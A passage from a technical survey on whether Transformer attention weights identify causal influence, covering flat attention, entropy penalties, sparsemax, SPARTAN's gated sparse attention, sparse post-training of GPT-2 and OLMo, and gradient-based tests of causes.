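A threshold of 0.2 selects exactly the three causes in run 1, but in run 2 it selects the block and the obstacle. If the differences between weights are pure noise, all orders of the five inputs are equally likely. Someone who trains one network and then picks the best threshold therefore has a 10 per cent chance of a perfect answer for this state, even though the weights contain no information about which inputs are causes. Testing on many states makes such luck less likely, but the threshold still might not work for the next network.

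Equal weights also don't mean equal influence, because the inputs can still differ in how much their value vectors and scores change.

### One flat layer spoils a plain product

The damage can spread from one layer to the whole graph. Take the first layer of the earlier example with three objects, and replace the second layer with uniform attention. The plain product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.167 & 0.333 \\ 0.5 & 0.167 & 0.333 \\ 0.5 & 0.167 & 0.333 \end{pmatrix}.$$

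Every row of the product is the average of the first layer's rows, so the pusher, the block and the obstacle all appear to have the same causes. A threshold of 0.3 marks the pusher and the obstacle as causes of all three objects, and the block as a cause of none, not even of its own next position. If the flat layer comes first instead, every entry of the product is 1/3.

Later layers can't make the rows differ again. Each row of their attention matrices adds up to 1, so they average identical rows and get the same row back. A single flat layer anywhere in the network therefore makes all the rows of the plain product equal.

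Adding the identity matrix for the residual connections limits the damage. With uniform attention in layer 2, the path matrix from the earlier section becomes

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.658 & 0.150 & 0.192 \\ 0.358 & 0.450 & 0.192 \\ 0.233 & 0.150 & 0.617 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At a threshold of 0.3, this gives the correct graph for a free push, with an arrow from every object to itself and one from the pusher to the block. Part of each diagonal entry comes from the identity matrix, which adds 1/4 regardless of the scene. The arrow from the pusher to the block comes from the first layer's weights, which the residual path carries past the flat layer.

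Averaging heads is less fragile than multiplying layers. Suppose one of eight heads gives the pusher 0.9 and the other four inputs 0.025 each, while seven heads are flat. The averages are 0.288 for the pusher and 0.178 for each of the others. The pusher still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 0.875 to 0.109, so noise in the flat heads can more easily hide it.

### Why heads become flat

A head can be flat because averaging the value vectors loses no information. If the value vectors of the pusher, the block and the obstacle are (49, 0, 0), (0, 50, 0) and (0, 0, 20), equal weights give an output of (16.3, 16.7, 6.7), and multiplying by 3 recovers all three positions. The feed-forward network can then work out that the pusher will hit the block and that the obstacle is out of the way. This proves that a flat head can pass on everything the prediction requires if the value vectors have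 enough entries, but not that training will find such a solution.

JACI, Chuck and colleagues' own method, shows that a similar arrangement works in practice. One of its networks gets information about the whole scene from an unweighted sum of all the inputs' embeddings, and then selects which inputs are causes. JACI identified the causes more accurately than any of the methods the researchers compared it with.

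Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much a text classifier's F1 score drops when its attention is forced to be flat. They trained each LSTM network twice, once with learned attention weights and once with equal weights on all the hidden states. The table gives the scores.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
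| Single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Equal weights lowered the score by more than 0.03 only on the two medical tasks. Even for diabetes, where the records average 1,858 tokens, the LSTM with equal weights scored far above the 0.404 of the network that averages words without any context. The LSTM had evidently gathered much of the relevant information before the averaging step. Because the weights were fixed, these results don't show that attention becomes flat when the weights are learned, but they do show that avoiding flat attention improves the score very little on some tasks.

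Attention is also nearly flat at the start of training, because small random matrices produce scores near zero and therefore weights near 1/*N*. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how long a network stays in this state. In its toy model, the input is a sequence of *T* random vectors with *d* entries each, and the correct output depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn which position matters and how to compute the output from the vector there.

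Each of these two tasks slows the other. Until the network has learned what to do with the relevant vector, attending to it more brings no improvement, so the scores get no training signal. But the network learns this slowly, because the vector makes up only 1/*T* of the average. Eventually a little progress on one task strengthens the signal for the other, and attention sharpens abruptly. Zucchet and colleagues derived that the time before this happens grows roughly in proportion to $T\sqrt{d}$, and their simulations closely matched the prediction. They found the same plateau and sudden transition in ordinary Transformers with two layers and four heads, where the plateau's length grew as about $T^{0.8}d^{1.29}$.

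A head may therefore be flat because training stopped too early. This explanation is less convincing for a scene with few objects. With 5 tokens of 4 entries each, $T\sqrt{d}$ is 10, compared with 4,096 for 512 tokens of 64 entries, so the toy model predicts a plateau about 1/400 as long. The toy model may underestimate the plateau for physical scenes, though, because its relevant position never changes. In the pushing task, the pusher matters only during contact, which is rare.

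Large numbers of inputs make flat attention hard to avoid. If all scores lie between −*B* and *B*, then

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}} \le \frac{e^{B}}{N e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{N}.$$

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in terms of the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They also proved that every softmax head in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary must distribute its weight more thinly as the input grows. They trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head concentrated its weight on the right item at those sizes, but its weights became more equal as the sets grew larger.

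The spreads measured in real models are small enough for the limit to matter. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread across its heads was 5.7, at which no weight can exceed about 0.07. The smallest spread in the larger Gemma 7B was 0.09, at which every weight is within 10 per cent of an equal share.

For five inputs, by contrast, the limit exceeds 1 once *B* is above 0.8, so it doesn't rule out any attention weight. A head can give one of five inputs a weight of 0.9 if its score is 3.6 higher than the others, which is well within the range measured in Gemma. Bounded scores can therefore explain flat attention over thousands of tokens, but can hardly explain it over a few inputs such as a pusher, a block and an obstacle.

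Multiplying all the scores by a factor that grows with *N* counteracts the dilution. If one of 100 inputs scores 1 higher than the other 99, which are tied, its weight is 0.03. Multiplying the scores by log 100, or 4.6, raises the weight to 0.50, and doubling that factor raises it to 0.99. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that a factor of log *N* marks the transition between scaling so weak that the tokens collapse toward a single direction and scaling so strong that each token attends only to itself.

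Hayase and Karakida (2026) argue in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right factor depends on the scores as well as on *N*. They count the inputs that score within a distance *t* of the highest one, *N*(*t*), and show that the transition occurs at a factor of about the largest value of log *N*(*t*)/*t*. Many inputs close to the top score require a larger factor than the same number far below it. When they let a small language model learn its own factor for each length, the factor grew more slowly than log *N*.

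Attention can also be flat because the tokens are alike, which gives them similar keys and therefore similar scores. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) describes this for samples whose elements have nearly the same embeddings, and proposes dividing the scores by a number that shrinks as the elements become more alike. This sharpens the weights, but dividing all the scores in a row by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If the obstacle ranks above the pusher before rescaling, it still does afterwards.

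Chuck and colleagues also conjecture that the separation in their own tests was poor because their networks trained on too little data, hundreds of thousands of tokens instead of the trillions used for many other attention models. The work of Zucchet and colleagues supports part of this, since a network's attention can remain flat if it trains too briefly. But they also found that repeating the same material shortened the plateau, so the number of distinct examples is not the only factor.

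### Attention at the level of guessing

Chuck and colleagues tested a network that used one token per variable and several attention heads to predict the outcome. They averaged each input's weight over the heads and called the input a cause if the average exceeded a threshold. They describe the threshold as 1/*N*, but they use *N* for both the number of heads and the number of inputs. They also searched for a better threshold, but the method did badly at every value they tried. An alternative rule, which required only that at least one head give an input enough weight, selected every input as a cause.

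Most of the tests used artificial data. Each variable was a short list of numbers, and the outcome always depended on one background variable. It depended on the other inputs only in states where a linear function of the variables exceeded a cut-off. The program that generated the data therefore recorded which inputs were causes in each state. Training used 90,000 states and testing used 10,000. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, alongside the errors of a method that thresholds gradients of a learned prediction model.

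| Possible causes of the outcome | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 48 | 8.8 |
| Two inputs, each with its own condition | 50 | 27 |
| Three inputs, each with its own condition | 47 | 41 |
| Three inputs with a shared condition | 50 | 17 |
| Last variable in a chain of causes | 46 | 46 |
| One input, with 20 numbers per variable instead of 4 | 43 | 8.0 |
| One input, active in under 10 per cent of states | 9.9 | 2.1 |
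| Pushing | 39 | 22 |
| Breakout | 16 | 10 |

These figures use the best threshold for each task and method, which makes the attention results look even worse. Every input counts as a cause if the threshold is very low, and none does if it is very high. One of these two answers must be right at least half the time, so a search that includes both extremes cannot give an error above 50 per cent, even if the scores are random.

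On the first six tasks, where each possible cause is active in roughly half the states, attention had errors of 43 to 50 per cent, little or no better than guessing. Since the causes are not active in exactly half the states, even the 43 per cent error could come from giving the same answer every time. The gradient method's results show that the causes were often learnable from these data, but not that the attention network had learned them, because the gradients may have come from a different network.

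Attention's 9.9 per cent error rate is no better than that of always answering "no cause". The cause is active in fewer than 10 per cent of states, so that answer would be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

The Breakout result is harder to interpret because the error of 16 per cent could be an average over the paddle and the bricks, or it could cover only the paddle. In this simplified version of the video game, a ball bounces off a paddle and three bricks. Contacts occur in under 1 per cent of steps, so Chuck and colleagues resampled the test states until about half of them included one. If the ball touches one object at a time, each of the four is a cause in about 12.5 per cent of states on average. Always answering "no cause" would then have an average error of about 12.5 per cent, lower than attention's if the 16 per cent is also an average. If the error covers only the paddle,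 16 per cent could be a good result. The error also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

The pushing result raises a similar problem. Chuck and colleagues resampled these states in the same way and used three obstacles. In states with contact, the action and the pusher are causes, sometimes together with an obstacle. On average, causes then make up about 17 to 25 per cent of the six inputs other than the block. Always answering "no cause" would therefore be wrong at most about 25 per cent of the time, yet the best attention threshold had an error of 39 per cent. Either the error covers only inputs that are causes more often, or the search left out thresholds high enough to select nothing.

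Perfectly flat heads cannot explain all these errors. Before measuring the errors, Chuck and colleagues had added a training penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its weight evenly. They report that the penalty stopped the heads from becoming flat. So the heads gave the inputs different weights, but the weights averaged over heads still failed to identify the causes.

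Averaging across heads may partly explain the flat weights. The penalty encourages each head to concentrate on one input, but it doesn't require different heads to put their weight on the same one. If five heads each give all their weight to a different input, every head is as sharp as possible, but the average weight is 0.2 for each of the five inputs.

### Ten Transformers and a robot arm

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested CoDA's way of reading attention on a simulated robot arm that pushes two cubes. They trained ten Transformers, each with three layers and four heads, and checked that all ten predicted the next positions accurately. They read the action's influence on each cube from the product of the layers' attention matrices and plotted an ROC curve for each network.

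The ROC curves for attention were poor, and they differed so much between networks that no single threshold suited them all. Armengol Urpí and colleagues plotted these curves without giving an area. They compared attention with the score they had adopted in place of CoDA's measure, which is based on mutual information. The ROC curves for that score had an area of about 0.9 and varied little across ten networks.

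This weakens the explanation that attention fails for lack of data. The robot task had 20,000 episodes of 100 steps, or two million records, compared with 90,000 training states in the artificial tasks of Chuck and colleagues. That is still tiny for a language model, but it was enough for accurate predictions and for a good score of another kind.

The test may have favored the mutual-information score. Armengol Urpí and colleagues had no record of true influence, so they counted the robot as able to influence a cube whenever the two were less than 7 centimetres apart. But a robot that close can move away without affecting the cube. The mutual-information score is computed over many possible actions from the same position, so it should agree with a distance rule, whereas attention weights describe a single action. If the weights correctly showed no influence while the arm moved away, the rule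 would mark them wrong.

Leaving out the identity matrix may have hurt as well. Armengol Urpí and colleagues followed CoDA in multiplying the attention matrices without it. They note that the resulting tables failed to show even an object's influence on its own next position. A residual connection carries that influence, and with three layers the identity would add at least 1/8 to each of these entries. If their networks had residual connections, as most Transformers do, this failure is weak evidence of what the networks had learned.

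The identity could have improved the scores for the action too. If one of the three layers was nearly flat, the plain product gave both cubes almost the same score, even when the arm was touching only one. The networks may also have differed in which layers were flat, which would make their curves vary. But Armengol Urpí and colleagues don't report a version with the identity, so we don't know how much of the failure it would have removed. Recalculating the scores of the same ten networks with the identity would show this without new training.

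In a second environment, a simulated kitchen, the attention scores indicated that the action had little influence on anything, including the robot itself. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the data. Flat attention would have given the same result, because they used a threshold of 0.3 and equal weights are below that in any scene with four or more tokens.

Missing arrows like these cause CoDA to create false records by swapping an object while the robot is moving it. An agent trained on CoDA's records was tested in kitchen layouts that differed from the training data. It opened the microwave in 7 per cent of attempts when CoDA used the whole attention graph, and never when CoDA used only the action's weights. When CoDA used the mutual-information score, the agent succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts.

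### How to recognize a flat head

A researcher can check for flat attention without knowing the true causes. The usual measure is entropy, which Veličković and colleagues use to track how sharp a head is:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j .$$

The entropy of the weights is 0 when one input has all the weight and log *N* when all the weights are equal. Dividing it by log *N* gives a number between 0 and 1 that can be compared across scenes with different numbers of objects. The table shows this ratio and the difference between the largest and smallest weights for several sets of five weights.

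| Weights | Entropy divided by log 5 | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every input | 1 | 0 |
| Run 1 of the free push | 0.9999 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 on one input, 0.15 on the others | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 on three inputs, 0 on the others | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 on two inputs, 0 on the others | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A head with an entropy ratio close to 1 can still be useful. When one of the five inputs gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.15 each, the ratio is still 0.93. The right value also depends on the scene. If the pusher drives the block against the obstacle, four of the five inputs are causes, and equal weights on those four give a ratio of 0.86. A fixed entropy cut-off would penalize a head that correctly identifies the causes of such a collision.

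The difference between the largest and smallest weight is easier to interpret when attention is nearly flat. If this difference tends to zero as *N* grows, attention has reached what Hayase and Karakida call rank collapse. They also measure the gap between the two largest weights, but it is less useful for finding causes because it is zero whenever two inputs share the top weight, as the pusher and the block could in a perfectly informative head.

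Both measures should be computed for each head before averaging, since sharp heads that attend to different inputs can have a flat average. It also helps to compare each head's weights across states, because a head that gives the pusher a weight of 0.6 whether or not the pusher touches the block is not flat, but its weights can't be used to tell when contact occurs.

Agreement across training runs helps distinguish small but real differences from noise. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared weights from different runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of weights lie from their average and ranges from 0 to 0.69. They found unstable attention on the diabetes task, as did *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), which reduced the instability by averaging the networks' parameters during training.

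For nearly flat heads, this divergence is misleading. It is only about 0.00005 between the two runs of the free push, but comparing their rankings of the five inputs shows that the rankings are almost unrelated. Where the true causes are known for some states, a researcher can also choose a threshold on one trained network and apply it to the others. In the robot-arm test, the same threshold gave the mutual-information score similar true and false positive rates in all ten networks, but no threshold did this for the attention scores.

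## Training attention to use fewer inputs

Training a network only to predict well does not discourage it from attending to the distant obstacle. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which one variable influences another and all the rest are irrelevant. The network can predict correctly as long as it gives the cause some weight, even if it gives irrelevant tokens more. A threshold on the attention weights may then select an irrelevant token or miss the cause.

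To make models attend to fewer inputs, some researchers penalize spread-out attention or open connections during training. Others replace the softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. These methods can make attention much sparser, but the inputs that remain are not necessarily the ones that caused the model's output.

### Penalizing entropy

Chuck and colleagues kept heads from becoming flat by penalizing the entropy *H*, adding −*a* log *a* to the training loss for each attention weight *a*. The penalty also made the inferred causes more accurate, which they take as a sign that minimality may be useful for training attention models. The errors on most of their tasks were still close to what guessing would give.

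The derivative of the entropy shows why sharper weights need not be more accurate. For an input with score $s_j$ and weight $a_j$,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_j} = -a_j(\log a_j + H).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises the score of every input whose weight exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the scores of the rest. When attention is nearly uniform, $e^{-H}$ is about 1/*N*, so the penalty magnifies small existing differences. In the first of the two invented runs of the free push, the action, the pusher and the block had weights slightly above 0.2, so the penalty would strengthen all three. In the second, only the block and the obstacle had weights slightly above 0.2, so the penalty would strengthen the obstacle and weaken the pusher. The prediction error can correct this only if attending to the wrong inputs makes the predictions worse.

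The penalty also favors a single input when there are two causes. It is lowest, at zero, when one input has all the weight. If the pusher has a weight of 0.6 and the block 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.51, so the penalty pushes the block's weight down.

A network can reduce the penalty without using less information from either input. Suppose the pusher and the block each have a weight of 0.5, with value vectors (49, 0) and (0, 50). The output is (24.5, 25). Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give the same output if the value vectors become (25.8, 0) and (0, 500). The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20. A weight threshold of 0.2 would then leave out the block, although its position still influences the output just as much.

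Averaging over heads can also hide sharp attention, as in the earlier example of five heads fixed on five different inputs. It is unclear from Chuck and colleagues' formula whether *a* is one head's weight or the average over heads. If it is the average, hidden sharp attention can't explain the poor accuracy, but the preference for one input is stronger, because the penalty is lowest when all heads attend to the same input.

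Chuck and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the gradients of their prediction model to make its output less sensitive to each input. The penalty did not significantly improve the results.

### Replacing the softmax

An entropy penalty can make softmax weights small but never exactly zero. Sparsemax and other members of the entmax family can produce exact zeros without a penalty. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* presents this ability as sparsemax's distinctive feature.

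A formula that can produce zeros won't necessarily do so. As long as all *N* inputs have positive weights, sparsemax gives

$$a_j = \frac{1}{N} + (s_j - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. With five inputs, none drops out until the lowest score is at least 0.2 below the average. The scores that produced the softmax weights in the first run of the free push differ by only 0.04, and sparsemax would turn them into weights between 0.18 and 0.22. So it doesn't cure flat attention when the scores themselves are nearly equal.

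Zero weights can also make it harder to learn about rare causes. If the obstacle has a weight of zero during a collision, a small change in its score doesn't change the prediction, so training on the error doesn't directly raise that score. The score can still rise when training adjusts the matrices, which all tokens share, for other tokens or states.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested whether sparser attention weights give better explanations of text classifiers. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they trained LSTM and Transformer models on film reviews, single sentences and newsgroup posts, and varied the attention's sparsity with an adjustable function called Sparsegen. They used gradients to measure how strongly each word influenced each internal representation. From these measurements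 they computed a normalized entropy, which is 0 if a representation depends on only one word and 1 if it depends equally on all of them.

Words were weakly related to the representations at the same positions, with or without sparse attention. Meister and colleagues also found no other plausible way to get from a sparse set of weights to a sparse set of influential words. Sparse attention agreed less with other measures of importance than ordinary attention did.

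One likely reason is that earlier layers had already mixed information from different words, as in Jain and Wallace's LSTMs. Sparsity may even encourage more mixing, because a network that can attend to only a few representations benefits from storing more information in each.

Meister and colleagues had no true causal graph for comparison, so they could test only agreement with other measures, not whether the arrows in a causal graph were correct. But when one attention layer is made sparse, information can still travel by other routes, so a penalty meant to remove causes has to cover whole paths through the network.

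### SPARTAN's penalty on paths

SPARTAN uses such a penalty to train its on-or-off gates. Each gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on the two tokens. Ordinary gradient descent can't train a sampled gate, because a small change in its probability usually leaves the sample at the same value, 0 or 1. Lei and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick, a standard workaround that replaces the jump between 0 and 1 with a steep but smooth function.

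They then penalize the expected number of paths between tokens, $E[|\bar{A}|]$, where $|\bar{A}|$ is the sum of the entries of the path matrix. The number of paths depends on which layers the open gates are in, which a penalty on the number of open gates alone would ignore. Suppose the pusher's token draws on the obstacle in layer 1, and the block's token draws on the pusher in layer 2. These two gates create three paths between different tokens, because information about the obstacle also reaches the block through the pusher. If the order is reversed, there are only two paths, because the pusher's token passes on its information before it receives anything about the obstacle.

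The number of paths can still differ from the number of causes. If the gate from the pusher to the block is open in both layers, one cause counts as two paths. But the penalty comes close to minimality as Chuck and colleagues define it, since they add up the listed causes over all states.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set by hand, and too strong a penalty removes every connection, as mentioned earlier. Lei and colleagues avoid this by limiting the prediction loss. They first measure the loss τ of a fully connected model, then look for the fewest paths that keep SPARTAN's loss *L* at or below that level:

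$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \ E[|\bar{A}|] + \lambda\,(E[L] - \tau).$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the number of paths. Training alternates between updating θ and λ. While the loss is above τ, λ rises and training puts more weight on accuracy. Once the loss falls below τ, λ shrinks and closing paths gets more weight. In an example run, the number of open connections first increased and then gradually fell while the predictions stayed accurate.

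This objective suits rare interactions. Suppose the obstacle matters in a share *p* of all states, and ignoring it adds an error *e* in each of them. A path that opens only in those states adds *p* to the expected number of paths, while closing it adds λ*pe* to the error term. Training should keep the path if λ*e* is greater than 1, however small *p* is. A single graph for all states would have to include the path in every state, adding 1 instead of *p* to the number of paths, so it would tend to leave out rare influences.

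The network still has to recognize those states. In the first layer, a gate depends only on the two tokens it connects, so the gate between the block and an adjacent obstacle cannot depend on whether the pusher is coming. A one-layer model would have to open that gate whenever the two are adjacent, so it would sometimes treat the obstacle as a cause of the block's position even when the block is untouched. With more layers, the block's token can receive information about the push before the gate opens. SPARTAN had three layers in the simulated tasks.

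### How close SPARTAN's graphs came to the true ones

Lei and colleagues measured the accuracy of the graphs with the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into another. When arrows run only from the present to the next moment, none can be reversed, so the distance is the number of missing arrows plus the number of false ones. In a free push, a graph that omits the action as a cause of the block's position and wrongly includes the obstacle has a distance of 2 from the correct graph.

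They tested SPARTAN in three environments. Their version of Pong has a ball, two paddles that follow it, and a score. CREATE is a physics simulation with three balls, a wall, a ladder that balls climb, and a cannon that fires them. In both, the models received images with the objects already separated and trained on several versions with different rules, such as added gravity. The third environment is a set of recorded traffic scenes with about 50 vehicles each.

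The table shows the average distance to the true graph, or to human labels for traffic. Lower numbers are better.

| Environment | SPARTAN | Transformer with a threshold | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | not tested |

SPARTAN produced sparser graphs with little or no loss of accuracy. Its prediction error was lower than the Transformer's in Pong (8.60 against 8.83) and CREATE (246.6 against 265.5), and almost the same in traffic (0.52 against 0.51).

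Lei and colleagues chose the Transformer's threshold to give the smallest distance from the true graph, which gave the Transformer one advantage in the comparison. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in practice without knowing the true graph. Even with this advantage, the thresholded weights may have been no more useful than an empty graph, meaning a graph with no arrows. In Pong, each of the four objects influences its own next state and the ball always influences both paddles, so an empty graph would have a distance of at least 6 if arrows from an object to itself count, and at least 2 if they don't. In CREATE, the six objects alone would make the distance at least 6 if those arrows count. The Transformer's distances of 6.37 and 6.29 are about what one would expect from an empty graph, although they would look somewhat better if the measure also includes arrows from the token that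 identifies the current rules.

The identity matrix automatically gives SPARTAN every arrow from an object to itself, so a fairer comparison is with a graph that contains only those arrows. In Pong, such a graph always misses at least the ball's two arrows to the paddles, so its distance is at least 2. SPARTAN's distance of 1.51 is lower, which shows that it found real influences between objects. The CREATE result is harder to judge, because a graph with only self-arrows would score better than SPARTAN if there were fewer than 1.17 interactions per step on average.

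The traffic result is weaker evidence because the labels are people's judgments of which vehicles mattered to a driver. Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective and use them only as a qualitative reference. In their examples, people mainly labeled vehicles in neighboring lanes as relevant. SPARTAN also attended mainly to vehicles in those lanes, while the Transformer attended to many irrelevant ones.

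SPARTAN's combination of gates, a path penalty and a limit on the loss can recover causal arrows between objects in at least one simple environment where thresholded attention failed. SPARTAN differs from the Transformer in all three, so these results do not show how much each contributes.

Lei and colleagues do not guarantee that training finds the true graph, and they leave the conditions for this to future work. The earlier example of a marker on top of the pusher shows how training can fail to find it. A model that uses the marker and one that uses the pusher have the same number of paths and predict equally well, so the penalty does not favor the one that uses the real cause. The limit on the loss also applies only to the average over all states, so a model can have a large error in a few collisions if its errors elsewhere are small enough.

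### Choosing connections as a decision problem

*Causal Process Models* replaces attention weights with a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to train the policies that make them. One policy chooses which pairs of objects interact, and a second chooses whether the resulting force affects one object of the pair or both. The network then updates each object using only the forces selected for it. Unlike a softmax, the policies can select nothing when no objects interact.

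The first policy computes the probability of an interaction much as SPARTAN does, with a sigmoid of a dot product. The main difference is that SPARTAN smooths the on-or-off choice during training to get a gradient, while this method keeps the choice binary. It alternates between training the prediction network on connections chosen by fixed policies, training a network that estimates the reward for each choice, and adjusting the policies to increase that reward.

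To keep the graph sparse, the objective penalizes each connection by 0.1, and the system discards any connection whose learned force vector is shorter than 0.1, so this method has a threshold too. The objective also rewards entropy, which Chuck and colleagues penalize. The reward is meant to keep the policies trying different connections early in training, before they settle on one graph. This is a sensible precaution because an entropy penalty can magnify accidental differences.

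In the test environment, objects have different weights, and each can push only lighter ones. The method generally predicted future states better than ten other models, including a Transformer, and its advantage grew for predictions further ahead. Good long-range predictions suggest that the selected connections are useful, but they do not establish that each one is correct.

The researchers did not compare their method with gates trained by the Gumbel-softmax trick, so it is unclear whether treating attention as a decision problem improves on SPARTAN's simpler approach. They also tested it only where objects interact in pairs. Their environment excludes cases where a pusher drives a block against an obstacle, which would involve two interactions at once.

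### Sparse attention in trained language models

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied SPARTAN's gates to language models after their main training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, groups this method with others that make a model easier to interpret by changing its training.

The method penalizes the expected number of open gates in each layer, whereas SPARTAN penalizes the number of paths. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion. They set the permitted loss slightly above that of the original model, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. These limits allow perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, to rise by about 2 and 4 per cent. They also added a term to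 the training objective that encouraged each sparse model to give the same predictions as its original.

After training, only 0.22 per cent of the possible attention connections remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on standard tests. In a preliminary experiment with LLaMA-3.2-1B, a sparse version with about 0.4 per cent of its connections found information in long texts about as well as a dense version. The sparse version's accuracy was 0.919 on one task and 0.922 on another, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for the dense version.

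The gates also nearly eliminated GPT-2's attention sink. In the original model, the first token received a large share of the attention throughout the later layers. In the sparse model, this share dropped sharply after the first three layers and was about zero from the sixth onward. The gates let a head pass on nothing, so it no longer has to put unused weight on a token.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for a model's behavior. They ranked attention heads by how much the answer changed when they replaced a head's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. Then they measured how many of the top-ranked heads they had to keep, with the rest frozen, to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a sequence of letters, and the sparse one needed nine. Across all tasks and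 both models, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many individual connections.

These smaller sets satisfy minimality better, but most of the language tasks have no agreed causal graph to compare them with. Arithmetic does have one, and Draye and colleagues also trained small four-layer networks to add two-digit numbers. In the examples they show, the ordinary network spread its attention over all the tokens. In the sparse network, each digit of the answer attended to the corresponding digits of the two numbers in the first layer. It attended to the carried digit in the second layer only when there was a carry.

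This pattern matches the usual method of addition, but its zeros rule out influence only for some changes to the input. In 23 + 14 = 37, nothing carries over, so the first digit of the answer would not attend to a carried digit. But changing 23 to 29 makes the answer 43, so the units digits do influence the first digit of the answer, even though the graph for 23 + 14 may not show it.

Draye and colleagues multiply the attention weights by the gates after the softmax has normalized them, so a token behind a closed gate can still affect the output through the softmax's denominator, as described earlier. When they trace influence between features, they treat closed connections as having exactly zero effect, but that analysis holds the attention weights fixed and so leaves out this effect.

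### Whether the sparse model reveals the original

Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. But their comparison of GPT-2 before and after sparse training is evidence that the training does not simply remove unimportant connections and reveal the ones the original model relied on.

On two tasks, the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent. Whether that is high depends on the number of heads compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 60 would overlap by 42 per cent on average, while two random sets of 10 would overlap by 7 per cent.

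The connections within heads overlapped much less. For each head, Draye and colleagues compared the open connections in the sparse model with an equal number of the largest attention weights in the original. Only about 5 to 10 per cent matched, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads. They conclude that the training reorganizes the computation rather than merely pruning it. They consider this unsurprising, since they aimed to produce a simpler model, not to preserve how the original worked.

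Draye and colleagues report that keeping only the largest attention weights in a trained model, without further training, breaks its performance. This is also evidence that the removed connections were not simply redundant. They must have mattered together, even if each had a small weight. The sparse model can do without them because its other parameters changed during hundreds of thousands of further training steps.

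The sparse model therefore shows that a network with few connections can perform the task nearly as well, but not which tokens influenced the original model's answer. Someone who uses the sparse model in place of the original can study its gates directly, because they belong to the model that produces the answers. But someone who wants to know why the original gave a particular answer can use the sparse model only to choose which inputs to test in the original.

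## Checking influence by intervention

To test a link that attention suggests, a researcher changes the input and runs the trained network again. The methods differ mainly in how much they change the input.

In the free push on the line, the pusher is at 49, the block at 50 and the obstacle at 20. If the pusher moves two units and a pushed block always ends one unit in front of it, the block ends at 49 + 2 + 1 = 52.

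### Gradients

To find causes from gradients, Chuck and colleagues count input *i* as a cause if

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} \right\rVert_1 > \tau ,$$

where $s_i$ is the input, $y$ the predicted outcome and $\tau$ the threshold. The bars mean that the sizes of all the derivatives are added up. This is the cheapest of the tests, since it works on an ordinary network and takes one backward pass for each number in the outcome.

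In the free push, the derivative is 1 for the action and the pusher, and 0 for the distant obstacle and the block's own starting position. A block that started at 50.1 would still end at 52, but one that started at 60 would have stayed there. The block passes the test of necessity, but its gradient is 0 because the gradient covers only small changes.

Real networks also have the opposite problem. Pandaram and colleagues found far fewer zero derivatives in their networks than in the simulators, so a gradient needs a threshold just as attention does. Chuck and colleagues used the true causes to set theirs, placing it halfway between the average gradient of those causes and the average gradient of the other inputs. This works well for a single cause but badly for several causes of different strength. If two causes have gradients of 2 and 0.2 and the non-causes average 0.05, the threshold is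 about 0.58 and the weaker cause is missed.

Wang and colleagues give gradients a firmer basis. They square the derivative of the log-probability of the outcome and average it over all states:

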